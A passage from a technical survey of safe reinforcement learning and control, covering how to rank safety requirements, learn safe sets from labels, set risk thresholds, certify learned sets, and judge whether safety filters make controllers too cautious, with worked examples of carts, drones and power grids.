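None of these methods can detect a bad order. With lane keeping ranked highest, PoSafeNet followed the ranking and crashed in 59 of 100 runs. The right order also depends on circumstances. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, points out that an ambulance on duty may need to put progress above some road rules and drive against the traffic. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) sorts the legal rules for car design into four levels by how binding they are, and compares British rules with American ones that differ. Xiao and colleagues describe a basic order that many jurisdictions could share and each would refine. Choosing the order is a decision for legislators and the public as well as control engineers.

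The best argument for ranking safety requirements is that it makes the controller's priorities explicit. When requirements conflict, the controller will follow some order in any case, and without a ranking that order depends on penalty weights or on what the software does when its optimization problem has no solution. A lawyer or safety inspector can read a ranking and object to it, but would have trouble doing so with a table of weights.

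After a controller sacrifices a lower requirement, the remaining guarantee covers only the higher one. In the pedestrian example, the car keeps the required clearance but is about 0.7 metres over the lane line by the time it passes the pedestrian. The two constraints don't limit this distance or require the next lane to be empty. A designer can add a limit by splitting the lower requirement in two, much like the primary and failsafe boundaries of the graceful controller. The car may then cross the lane line if necessary, but it must stay on the road and keep its clearance from other cars. However, requirements that may not be sacrificed can again conflict with each other.

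The top-ranked requirement also has to be achievable on its own. If the car could move sideways at no more than 0.5 m/s, it could not meet the pedestrian limit of 0.7 even if it did not have to stay in a lane. Lee and colleagues state that their program always has a solution, but the definition of a barrier function they use allows actions of any size. Applying the ranking only to the next action can also leave too little room to meet the top requirement a few steps later.

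The level-by-level shields may offer a way to avoid this, at least for machines small enough to model on a grid. The program computes a table of permitted actions for each level up to the top one. If the top level permits no action, the controller could fall back to the highest level that does. When the car is at 7 metres, after 1 and 4, the controller would drop the acceleration limit and use the speed-level table, which already excludes every action that would later force the car past 9 metres or over the speed limit. This works only if the machine can physically exceed the dropped limit, so it would not help if the acceleration limit is the most the brakes can do.

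## Estimating a state's safety level from data

A designer needs a model of the machine to compute a shield or a stopping margin. Nobody has an accurate model of a robot arm lifting an open bag whose contents may spill, but anyone watching can tell whether they have spilled. In such cases, a program has to estimate the safe set, or each state's safety level, from recorded runs and labels from people or sensors.

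### What a yes-or-no label leaves open

In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) consider a cleaning robot that must not roll down the stairs or vacuum up its owner's belongings. The owner can easily say whether an action is safe, but would struggle to score it. However, a yes or no carries much less information than a number.

The cart from the first section is approaching a wall at 4 m/s and needs 4 metres to stop. The program isn't given this stopping distance, only the fact that a single boundary separates unsafe distances from safe ones. Suppose it has six labels: unsafe at 1, 2 and 3 metres, and safe at 8, 9 and 10 metres. The boundary could be anywhere between 3 and 8 metres. Bennett and colleagues call this range the *region of disagreement*, because boundaries that fit all the labels can classify the states inside it differently.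 Adding more labels from beyond 8 metres would not shrink the region, no matter how many were added.

Suppose the program instead receives the stopping margin, which is known to change linearly with distance. The margin is 4 metres at a distance of 8 metres and 6 metres at a distance of 10. The line through these two points reaches zero at 4 metres, so two safe tests locate the boundary without a collision. If each measurement could be wrong by 10 centimetres, the boundary would lie between about 3.4 and 4.5 metres, an uncertain region about 1 metre wide instead of 5. This extrapolation is only as good as the assumption of a straight line. Grease on the last few metres of track would move the boundary, but the estimate from these two measurements would still be 4 metres.

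SABRE, an algorithm by Bennett and colleagues, keeps a list of candidate safety rules and allows only actions that every remaining candidate classifies as safe. It rewards the robot for reaching the region of disagreement, where the candidates disagree about some action. Between runs, a person labels those actions, which the robot has not taken, and SABRE discards every candidate that the labels contradict. In the cart example, a label at 5.5 metres would halve the region of disagreement, and four such labels would reduce it from 5 metres to about 30 centimetres. SABRE therefore needs few labels. For a policy whose reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best safe policy's, the bound on the number of labels grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, while the bound on the number of runs grows at least as fast as $1/\epsilon$.

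SABRE guarantees that the robot never takes an unsafe action, even during training, and that with probability at least $1-\delta$ its final policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the best safe one. The first guarantee holds with certainty if the true safety rule is among the candidates and the designer already knows one policy that is always safe, such as standing still. The second also requires limits on the complexity of the task and of the safety rule. In a small simulated task with 7,000 runs, SABRE took no unsafe actions, ended with a near-optimal policy, and requested labels for about 0.2% of the state–action pairs it encountered.

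A machine that is already moving fast cannot simply stand still to stay safe. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, point out that even a Formula 1 driver has no safe action left when the car is 1 metre from a brick wall at 100 km/h. Where SABRE requires a policy known to be safe in every state, their algorithm uses a cautious policy that changes the state only slightly at each step, such as driving slowly at a constant speed. It also assumes that similar states and actions are similarly safe. Under these conditions, all actions for the rest of a run will be safe with probability at least $1-\delta$, which is a weaker guarantee than SABRE's certainty.

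More recent work tries to recover a gradual margin from binary labels. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm pick up an open bag using only camera images, which people had labelled as showing a failure or not. A network trained to separate the two groups gives almost the same value to every safe image, and the value drops sharply at the boundary. A barrier function built on this network does not separate slightly risky actions from harmless ones until the bag is about to spill. They therefore penalise steep changes in the network's output, which produces a gradual margin from the same labels. They also train the safety estimate on actions from both the task policy and the safe policy, because the filter must evaluate the task policy's actions. With their filter, the arm completed its task safely in 80% of attempts, compared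 with 38% with a filter that switches between the two policies.

They prove that, under their conditions on the dynamics, the steepness of the safety value function is at most proportional to that of the margin, so a smooth margin is sufficient for a smooth value function. The theorem does not show that a smooth margin is necessary, though they suggest it is, and in their simulated car a steep margin did remove the early warning even with a perfect model. The labels still contain no distances. A margin of 0.5 is the network's interpolation between images, so a designer who wants to start a warning level there would first have to test how close the bag is to spilling at that value.

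### A critic that estimates the chance of failure

A probability of failure is easier to interpret. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a safety critic like the one in Recovery RL to estimate the chance of failure after the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. (The safety function of Hans and colleagues estimated the lowest future reward instead.) The only label is $I(s)$, which is 1 if the robot has fallen, dropped its load or otherwise failed, and 0 if it has not. The critic learns to satisfy

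$$Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ the next action and $\gamma$ a discount factor just below 1. The value is 1 after a failure. Before one, it is the average value at the next step multiplied by $\gamma$. One label at the end of a run can thus affect the estimates for all the states that led to it.

Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic where failures do little damage, such as in simulation or at low speed. The robot then learns a harder task while the program removes every action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. A simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 m/s fell about 5% of the time while it learned to walk at 0.4 m/s, and about three times as often without the critic.

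Another test used a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits and random errors in the robot's movements. The robot took the long way round with a threshold of 5% and crossed the bridge with a threshold of 20%. The same critic can therefore produce noticeably different behaviour at different thresholds, which is what a designer of safety levels needs.

However, the output is not quite a probability. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a fall that is certain to happen in 20 steps has a value of only 0.12, so a threshold of 20% would accept it. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026) found a related error on a simulated pendulum in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*. On a grid model, they computed the set of states from which a controller can keep the pendulum near upright forever, and compared it with the set from a discounted calculation. The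 discounted set was slightly too large with discount factors of about 0.99 and 0.98 per step, and clearly too large with 0.97. From each of the extra states, every policy has some chance of failing to keep the pendulum near upright.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) instead trains a critic to overestimate the probability of failure, so that its mistakes tend to make the robot too careful. According to *EigenSafe* (2025), learned critics are often tied to a particular measure of risk and are not calibrated. If a critic is calibrated, about 5% of runs from states it rates at a 5% probability of failure will end in failure. Designers should therefore check a critic's output against actual failures before treating it as a probability.

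### Several thresholds on one estimate

If a machine and its policy are deterministic, each state leads to one future, so its probability of failure is either 0 or 1, and every threshold between them gives the same safe set. With random disturbances, the same state can lead to many futures. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that membership of the safe set then has to be probabilistic, because even the best policy has some chance of failing from much of the state space. A set containing only risk-free states would often be too small to use, which is also the problem with the strict definition of Hans and colleagues.

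Omidi and colleagues define a whole family of sets. With $\mathcal{C}$ for the states outside the failure set, the probabilistic safe set at level $\delta$ is

$$\mathcal{K}_\delta = \{s \in \mathcal{C} : \text{some policy keeps the system in } \mathcal{C} \text{ forever with probability at least } \delta\}.$$

A state that meets a strict requirement also meets every looser one. Failure thresholds of 1%, 5% and 20% therefore give three nested sets, $\mathcal{K}_{0.99} \subseteq \mathcal{K}_{0.95} \subseteq \mathcal{K}_{0.80}$, and a designer can assign a different response to each boundary.

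Suppose the cart's wheel grip varies from run to run, so that its stopping distance from 4 m/s is normally distributed with a mean of 4 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the cart brakes fully at once, the risk of a collision is 1% from 5.16 metres away, 5% from 4.82 metres and 20% from 4.42 metres. The designer could forbid acceleration at the first distance, require gentle braking at the second and full braking at the third.

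This would be a poor design, because all three boundaries lie within 75 centimetres, which the cart covers in less than 0.2 seconds. Full braking would replace gentle braking almost as soon as it began, and the risk would by then be at least 20%. The spacing of the boundaries depends on how random the machine's behaviour is and not on how fast it can slow down, which determines the distance a response needs. With a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the boundaries would be ten times closer together. An early warning needs to be based on distance or time, or on extremely small probabilities.

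Probability levels also need a time horizon, because even a tiny risk per step accumulates. *EigenSafe* notes that over an infinite horizon, the probability of staying safe is typically zero from every state unless the system can be made almost surely safe, so this probability can't be used to rank states. Omidi and colleagues avoid this problem in the pendulum example by capping the random disturbance. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Multi-scale Voltage Dynamics Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead estimates the highest probability of keeping a power grid's voltages safe over a finite period. In the cart example, the horizon is a single stop.

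A set such as $\mathcal{K}_{0.95}$ is generally not forward invariant. When a cart with a 5% risk of collision starts to brake, it soon becomes clear how good the grip is. In 95 of 100 runs the risk falls to zero, and in the other five it rises to 100% and the cart leaves the set, whatever the controller does. The risk can also add up over repeated visits to the boundary. If the task brings the cart to the 5% boundary ten times, and full braking takes over each time, the chance of at least one collision is about 40%.

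A limit on the risk of the whole run prevents this accumulation. Omidi and colleagues simulate a ship that has to reach a port in gusty wind without hitting an island or leaving the river. It can also drop anchor in a patch of shallow water and stay there. For each required level of safety, they compute the policy most likely to reach the port.

| Required chance of never hitting anything | Reaches the port | Anchors for good | Hits the island or the bank |
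|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8.3% | 86.7% | 5.0% |
| 85% | 40.1% | 44.9% | 15.0% |
| 65% | 66.9% | 0% | 33.1% |

Requiring the ship to stay safe in 95% of runs makes it almost useless as transport. A 65% requirement doesn't restrict it, because the policy most likely to reach the port already stays safe in 66.9% of runs.

The best policy sometimes has to remember whether it has switched plans. It starts by heading for the port, and at some random moment it may switch permanently to a second policy, which can include dropping anchor. Two ships in the same position may therefore have to act differently if only one has switched. A table with one response for each state cannot express this, even if the response is a random choice. In these simulations, the policy with memory was up to 16% more likely to reach the port than the memoryless policy from the same method, though at some safety requirements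 there was no difference.

### When the estimate is wrong

In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) learn a single value function that should be positive in safe states and negative in states that are unsafe or beyond recovery. They prove that a filter with a threshold of zero keeps the machine safe if the value function is exact. They acknowledge that the guarantee is lost in practice because a learned function is never exact, so they raise the threshold until the filter works, including on a soft robotic limb.

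How far to raise it depends on the size of the error. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that tighter constraints can preserve safety when the learning error has a known bound. The proof applies to a method that learns from an expert controller that is already safe. The paper offers no formal guarantee for its reinforcement learning method, because the error could in principle be unbounded.

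A binary filter depends on a single boundary. If the filter places the cart's boundary at 3.5 metres instead of 4, a cart at 4 m/s brakes too late and hits the wall at 1.4 m/s. If it places the boundary at 6 metres, the cart only loses time. With several levels, an error in one boundary can do less damage. When only the warning boundary is wrong, the cart may start to slow down late, but the correct danger boundary can still trigger full braking in time. An error in only the danger boundary is less harmful because the cart has already lost some speed before it gets there.

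Boundaries derived from one critic tend to be wrong at the same time. Suppose the critic learned from the runs described above, which took place on dry rails. On wet rails the average braking deceleration is only 1.6 m/s², so the mean stopping distance rises to 5 metres. Assume that the standard deviation is still 0.5 metres and that the critic has no information about the rails.

| Boundary | Distance from the wall | Estimated risk | Actual risk on wet rails |
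|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 5.16 m | 1% | 37% |
| Middle | 4.82 m | 5% | 64% |
| Inner | 4.42 m | 20% | 88% |

The actual risks assume full braking from each boundary, so a gentler response at the outer one would be even riskier. The 1-metre error is larger than the distance between the outer and inner boundaries, so every boundary is in the wrong place. A binary filter that braked fully at the outer boundary would do at least as well as the three levels. Deliberate pessimism, as in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, moves all the boundaries away from the wall. This helps if the added caution exceeds the error, but it does not make the boundaries independent.

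The labels can also introduce a shared error. *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna et al., 2021) counts a state as safe if the robot has previously completed its task from there, and trains a classifier to recognise such states from camera images. A safe state can then get the wrong label because the robot made a mistake later in the run. To reduce this error, the method gives each state part of the next state's rating if that is higher. It also adjusts the classifier's cut-off during operation, so a state can enter or leave the safe set while its rating stays the same. Safety levels based on this classifier would inherit the labelling errors, and would need fixed cut-offs to keep the same meaning.

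Safety levels are much more valuable when they rest on independent evidence. Suppose two checks each miss 1 dangerous state in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss the same state once in 10,000 dangerous states. If both use the same critic, the second may catch nothing that the first missed. Even a rare shared cause of failure matters. If dirt on a shared camera defeats both checks in 1 dangerous state in 500, the joint miss rate is at least twenty times what it would be with independent errors.

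Evidence from separate software is not necessarily independent. A second network trained on the same dry runs would also place the boundaries too close to the wall on wet rails, as would a formula that assumes braking at 2 m/s². A level based on the deceleration the cart measured at its last stop would use a mean stopping distance of 5 metres, if the rails were already wet at that stop.

Safety also depends on how a controller combines the evidence. In Chen and Nan's guardrail, the recovery policy takes over only if the learned risk is high and the robot is also very close to an obstacle. This prevents unnecessary takeovers, but the policy fails to take over when either check misses a real danger. If two independent checks each miss 1 in 100 dangerous states, a controller that requires both to raise an alarm will miss about 2 in 100. To catch dangers that one check misses, the controller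 has to act when either check raises an alarm.

### Checking a learned set

A designer can test a learned set without trusting the critic that produced it. The simplest method is to draw random states from the set and simulate the controller from each one. If the controller failed from more than 10% of the states in the set, the chance of 66 independent draws all succeeding would be less than $0.9^{66}$, or about 0.1%. After 66 successes with no failures, the designer can be 99.9% confident that the controller fails from at most 10% of the set. Lowering that limit to 1% at the same confidence would take 688 successes.

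Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use a more elaborate version for a learned policy that has to reach a target while avoiding collisions. Before operation, a *global* test finds a coarse, cautious subset of the states that the learned value function rates as safe. During operation, a *local* test examines the states around the machine's current position and recovers some that the global test excluded. In words, the guarantee for each test has the form

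$$\Pr_{\text{samples}}\Big(\Pr_{x}\big(x \text{ is certified, but the policy fails from } x\big) \le \epsilon\Big) \ge 1 - \beta.$$

The inner probability is over randomly drawn states, and the outer one accounts for the chance of an unlucky set of test samples. Smith and colleagues use $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.001$ and 158 samples. They need more than 66, presumably because their method also uses the samples to choose the boundary. A smaller $\epsilon$ would have required more samples than they could process during flight. In the three-way terminology of guarantee strengths, this is a probabilistic guarantee that applies only to randomly drawn starting states.

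The two tests create levels based on confidence. The learned policy flies the machine in states that either test certifies. Smith and colleagues say that no safety guarantee is possible in other states, where a model-based controller tries to steer the machine back into a certified region. This controller samples many possible action sequences, starting from the learned policy's output.

The full method was tested on a simulated drone race with 12 state variables. The drone had to overtake an opponent and pass through a narrow gate first, without touching the gate's edges or flying into the air the opponent pushed downwards. Across 500 starting states, the full method succeeded more often than controllers with a barrier-function filter or soft safety constraints. It also did better than the learned policy alone, the model-based controller alone, and a version that switched controllers without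 using the learned policy.

In a separate timing experiment, the model-based fallback was active in 38% of steps, so the drone spent much of the race in states that neither test had certified. Each step took an average of 126 milliseconds on a powerful desktop computer, longer than the intended 100 milliseconds between commands. The global certificate took less than a second, and Smith and colleagues expect that precomputing more of it would reduce the delay. They have not yet tested the method on a real drone.

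The value of $\epsilon$ also does not limit the chance that a particular flight will fail. Suppose a test certifies the cart at 4 m/s for every distance from 3.5 to 8.5 metres, but the cart always needs 4 metres to stop. Only the distances below 4 metres are wrongly certified. They make up 10% of the range, so the set meets the limit if the test draws distances uniformly. But if the filter brakes only at 3.5 metres, a cart that keeps heading for the wall will crash every time. Smith and colleagues state that their limits apply to the states they sample for testing, not to the states the drone encounters in flight. A designer can reduce this problem by drawing more test states from near the boundary, where the controller is most likely to need the filter.

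*Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) presents a procedure that looks for the largest set it can certify by choosing a cut-off on a learned value function, with the same two parameters $\epsilon$ and $\beta$. Each safety level needs its own test, so a designer would run the procedure three times to certify three levels. With $\beta = 0.001$ each time, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong is at most 0.3%. The certificates would show whether the critic had misplaced a boundary for the simulated machine, but they would not reveal an error in the simulator. For example, if the simulator models only dry rails, the procedure would certify the same three levels on a wet day.

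## What grading adds to a binary filter, and what each costs

Every extra safety level needs another boundary, which somebody has to place and test. That work is worthwhile only if several levels can do something a single safe set cannot.

### Rebuilding a ladder of levels from binary sets

Suppose a scheme has levels from 0 (safest) to $n$. For each $i$ from 0 to $n-1$, let $S_i$ be the set of states at level $i$ or safer. These sets are nested, each inside the next, and a program can recover the level of a state $x$ by counting the sets that do not contain it:

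$$L(x) = \#\{\,i : x \notin S_i\,\}.$$

If the designer assigns each value of this count its original response, the machine receives the same commands as before. For example, three yes-or-no tests can replace Rashid's four-level robot monitor. A finite set of graded levels is therefore no more expressive than a collection of binary sets.

A single set can even represent a graded table of responses if it classifies pairs of states and actions, because it can contain exactly the pairs that the table permits. An ordinary shield also defines such a set, but it tries to include every action after which the machine can stay safe, whereas a graded table deliberately leaves out some of those actions, such as driving fast when a person is 8 metres away.

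Some graded schemes need slightly more than a finite collection of nested safe sets. Hysteresis depends on the previous level, so the state has to include it. AutoSafe's blend changes continuously, so a finite number of sets can only approximate it. Some levels have no natural order, as with the three carts that were unsafe in different ways, and their sets overlap without being nested.

Writing the levels as sets also makes them easier to check. The cart that slowed gently and then hit a person had its warning threshold at 7 metres and its danger threshold at 1 metre. Neither set of distances is controlled invariant, because a cart moving forward at exactly 7 metres leaves the first set whatever the controller does. Sets based on stopping distance don't have this problem. Let $p$ be the distance to a stopping point 1 metre short of any obstacle. The inner set contains the states from which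 gentle braking at 1 m/s² is enough, and the outer set those from which full braking at 2 m/s² is enough:

$$S_0 = \{p \ge v^2/2\}, \qquad S_1 = \{p \ge v^2/4\}.$$

At 4 m/s, the boundary of the inner set is at $p$ = 8 metres and that of the outer set is at 4 metres. If a person steps onto the track 6 metres ahead of the cart, $p$ is 5 metres, so the cart is outside the inner set but still inside the outer one. One second of full braking slows the cart to 2 m/s and leaves $p$ at 2 metres, where gentle braking is enough again.

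A barrier function on the inner set alone would not have been enough. With a gain of 1 per second, it first brakes at 1.75 m/s² and then eases off, and the cart passes the stopping point at about 0.85 m/s. A second barrier condition on the outer set prevents this, and the brakes can always satisfy it. Here, the second boundary protects the person, and two ordinary binary filters are enough to enforce both boundaries.

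### Information that one safe set does not contain

The outer set in this example required a second stopping calculation. In general, a designer can't avoid such work by reading levels off an existing barrier function, with high values counting as very safe and low values as nearly unsafe. Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026) prove this in *On the Degree of Safety*. Given a valid barrier function, they pick any finite number of states strictly inside the safe set and assign each one any positive value and any slope. Another valid barrier function for the same set has exactly those values and slopes.

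The construction multiplies the original function by a positive factor that differs from 1 only near the chosen states. The sign never changes, so the safe set stays the same. The new function may be much steeper, but a higher gain compensates for that. For the carts with stopping margins of 0.1 and 36 metres, such a function could assign 36 to the first and 0.1 to the second and still certify the same safe set.

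Any score computed from a barrier function's value and slope at a state therefore depends on which function the designer chose. Lin and colleagues point out that, as a result, the reward some designers add for high barrier values in reinforcement learning can favour a state closer to the boundary over one further away.

A margin of 36 metres of braking distance is still meaningful, but its meaning comes from the braking model and can't be determined from the safe set alone. Distance to the safe set's boundary also doesn't depend on the barrier function, but it ignores how the machine moves.

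Whether a filter can find a permitted action is another poor measure of safety. Lin and colleagues give an example in which the safe set is $-1 \le x \le 1$, the barrier function is $h = 1 - x^2$, and the dynamics (with their one constant set to 1) are

$$\dot x = x(1-x^2) + xu, \qquad |u| \le \tfrac14.$$

At $x = 0.6$, $h$ falls by at least 0.28 per second whatever the controller does. A gain of 1/4 permits a fall of only 0.16 per second, so no action passes the filter, even though the controller can keep this system in the set forever. A gain of 1/2 raises the limit to 0.32, and the filter then works everywhere in the set. Lin and colleagues call the failure at 1/4 *representational* infeasibility, which a better function or gain may fix. Infeasibility is *intrinsic* if the set is not controlled invariant, in which case no barrier function for that set can work. A designer with several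 nested sets has to check each one for both kinds of infeasibility.

As an alternative, Lin and colleagues propose the *invariance authority demand*, which measures how much control authority the machine needs to stay in the set and does not depend on the choice of barrier function. Like Heim and colleagues' options count, it concerns the machine's ability to avoid failure, so it would not distinguish a cart heading for foam from one heading for a person.

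Severity therefore cannot be computed from a single safe set and has to come from outside it. The four Siemens classes need only one failure label because they do not rank harm. A scheme with a primary and a failsafe boundary needs two labels, and a scheme that also separates bruises from deaths needs a label for each. This extra information is the main thing grading can add.

### Whether hard filtering makes a controller timid

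Critics of binary filters say that a learner whose actions are constantly overruled will never become good at its task. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) notes that restricting exploration to a safe subset may limit the performance a learner can reach. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) describes a more immediate problem. When a failsafe controller takes over, the robot may brake abruptly or stop completely, and then it needs time to recover.

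One remedy is to penalize interventions, but the penalty was hard to tune. In one navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 did not change how often the shield intervened. A penalty of 0.1 led the program to avoid interventions above all else, and its task performance collapsed.

Each action of the learned policy lasts for several short time steps, but the shield normally verifies only the next step followed by a stop, so it may let an action begin and then interrupt it halfway. Thumm and colleagues' own remedy is to verify the whole action, followed by a stop, before it begins. If this check fails, the program either tries random alternatives until one passes or aims for a nearby point that the robot can reach safely. In a simulated task with a robot arm and a person, this reduced interventions from 2.5% of steps to about 0.25%. Random replacement did not lower the reward, and aiming for a nearby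 point lowered it slightly.

The original shield stays active, so its guarantee does not depend on the early check. This is in effect a two-level scheme whose levels use the same safety rule and differ only in how far ahead they check. The scheme makes the robot's behaviour smoother without using any information about severity.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, a paper by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, argues that filtering need not limit final performance. Its theorem concerns a *perfect* filter, which leaves an action unchanged if every state the action could lead to is in the maximal safe set, and otherwise replaces it with an action that meets this condition. The filter is part of the learning program's environment, and the program needs no information about it.

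The theorem has three parts. The system never leaves the maximal safe set during training. A learning algorithm that would converge without the filter also converges with it. A policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the filtered environment is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's reward, as long as the same filter stays on after training.

The proof, in the extended version of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), rests on a simple equality. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action that comes out of the filter when the program proposes $a$ in state $s$, $r$ the reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor, $V$ the value of the next state $s'$, and $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ the set of safe actions. Then

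$$\sup_{a \in A}\Big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,\phi(s,a)\big]\Big\} = \sup_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,a\big]\Big\}.$$

The filter allows all safe actions and no others, so both sides choose from the same options. The extended version also proves that the filter could not be more permissive, because any policy that sometimes takes an action outside the safe set of actions has some chance of eventually failing.

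The conditions are demanding. Training has to start in the maximal safe set, which must not be empty. Rewards must be bounded, and both the rewards and the dynamics must stay fixed over time, so the theorem does not cover rails that get wet. The convergence result also assumes that the program still explores enough with the filter on. The theorem does not limit how long learning takes, and it compares results only with the best safe policy, which may earn less than the best unsafe one.

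The hardest condition to meet is having a perfect filter, because the maximal safe set of most machines takes too much computation to find exactly. A filter with a smaller set can rule out the best policy. In the gas-turbine benchmark, for example, a filter that kept the fuel setting at or below 0.5 would reduce the average reward by at least 14% from the best possible. The criticism that filters are too cautious therefore applies to those with small safe sets, but not to filtering in general.

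The hard switch's poor results in the AutoSafe experiments do not contradict the theorem, because the switch's safe set was probably much smaller than the maximal one and training stopped after a finite time. A blend may still learn faster, which the theorem does not rule out.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in two tasks, using five random seeds for each. In one, the car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the other, it had to drive quickly along a circle inside a square wall. They learned a fallback policy and used it in two filters. One relied on a learned safety value, and the other simulated the fallback after each proposed action, as in predictive shielding.

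The simulation-based filter had no violations in either task. The value-based filter had some because its learned estimate was imperfect, but it had fewer than the two methods without a filter. With both filters, final performance matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods. On the circle task, the simulation-based filter also learned faster and ended with a higher reward, probably because the program spent less time on runs that ended at the wall.

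Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense, so these results suggest that a good approximation can be enough. But the tasks left room for error, because this car can always stay safe by stopping, which an aircraft cannot do.

### Enlarging the certified set

If small safe sets cause the timidity, a designer can try to certify a larger one. Ong and colleagues do this by merging several controlled invariant regions. PS2-RL, the method in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026), instead learns a better backup policy. Like the braking controller of Gacsi and colleagues, it uses its backup policy to extend a small base set around a steady operating point into a larger certified set.

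In the first phase, a program trains the backup policy with a reward that depends only on safe arrival. If the machine reaches the base set safely after $N$ steps, the value is

$$\beta^N, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1,$$

and if it breaks a constraint or never arrives, the value is zero. With $\beta = 0.99$, arriving after 10 steps is worth 0.90 and arriving after 50 steps 0.61. The program therefore learns to arrive safely and quickly, which brings more states within reach of the base set. As in predictive shielding, nobody has to certify the learned policy.

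In the second phase, the task policy learns with the filter attached. The filter finds the closest permitted action, and the training algorithm can calculate how changing the proposed action changes the result. Yun and colleagues prove that the final policy is safe if the machine starts in the certified set and the model is correct. They also prove that the best filtered policy matches the best safe policy if the backup policy certifies at least one optimal safe policy. This condition is a more practical version of Oh and colleagues' condition, because the certified set need not be maximal.

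They tested PS2-RL on a simulated vehicle with three state variables and a quadrotor with ten, and chose reference paths that left the safe region. The vehicle had to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre while following a curve that swung 2.5 metres to each side. The quadrotor had to stay under a 3-metre ceiling while following a vertical loop that peaked at 3.5 metres. The table gives the average tracking error across trained models, excluding the highest and lowest quarters, and the share of 10,000 test runs with no violation.

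| Method | Vehicle: sideways error | Vehicle: safe runs | Quadrotor: position error | Quadrotor: safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty for violations | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| High penalty for violations | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| Barrier-function filter | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| Predictive shielding | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
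| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

The last two rows are the most informative because the methods differ only in the backup policy. Learning the backup policy increased the measured size of the vehicle's certified set from 0.23 to 0.33 and nearly halved the tracking error. For the quadrotor, the share of relevant states from which the backup could recover rose from 60% to 84% overall and from 35.5% to 69.3% near the ceiling. In a separate test with a longer backup horizon, the vehicle's certified set covered 98% of the maximal safe set on the cross-section that Yun and colleagues examined. The comparison with the barrier-function filter on the quadrotor is less fair because that filter could correct the thrust but not the rotation.

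A quadrotor policy that received the filter only after training was as safe as one trained with it, but its tracking was 41–45% worse. This supports Oh and colleagues' advice to use the same filter in training and in operation. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from a policy that had trained with it, no run was safe.

Training took about 13.5 hours on one graphics processor for the quadrotor with only a ceiling, and each decision then took 0.62 milliseconds. The computation needed to simulate the backup grows with the cube of the number of state variables, much more slowly than the exponential growth of a grid. PS2-RL needs an accurate model, though, and its proofs assume no disturbances. It guarantees nothing if a gust pushes the quadrotor out of the certified set, which is the situation a failsafe level is meant to handle.

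### A power-grid shield that looks one step ahead

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) concludes that safety constraints alone make a grid controller too conservative. The paper's shield simulates each proposed action one step ahead and rejects it if any line would carry more than 98% of its permitted load, in which case the grid operator does nothing for that step. In the hierarchical version, a high-level policy proposes changes to the network and the shield checks them.

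In one test, a small simulated grid lost a transmission line and the controller had to keep it running for up to 200 steps.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line load | Actions rejected per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield helped a lot, but the average peak load with it was still 114%, so it did not enforce the limit that Malik describes as a hard invariant. A one-step check cannot guarantee that a safe action will exist at the next step, and doing nothing does not relieve a line that is already overloaded.

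The evidence that shielding is too conservative is weak. In the comparison on a larger grid, the shield-only controller chose its actions at random, so its results are little evidence of how a shield affects a trained policy. Both this controller and the trained policy without a shield survived all 200 steps, so the test was too easy to show whether either component was necessary. The stress test results are averages over only 20 runs, and the study's text still contains an instruction to insert the final charts.

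Grid operators would also want an earlier warning. Malik's shield cannot detect the alert state because it does not simulate further equipment failures. A designer could add a second test that simulates them and triggers a milder response, such as moving generation in advance. The two binary tests would then form a graded scheme, and its value would come from the second test's list of possible failures.

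### Sets that the state may leave for a few steps

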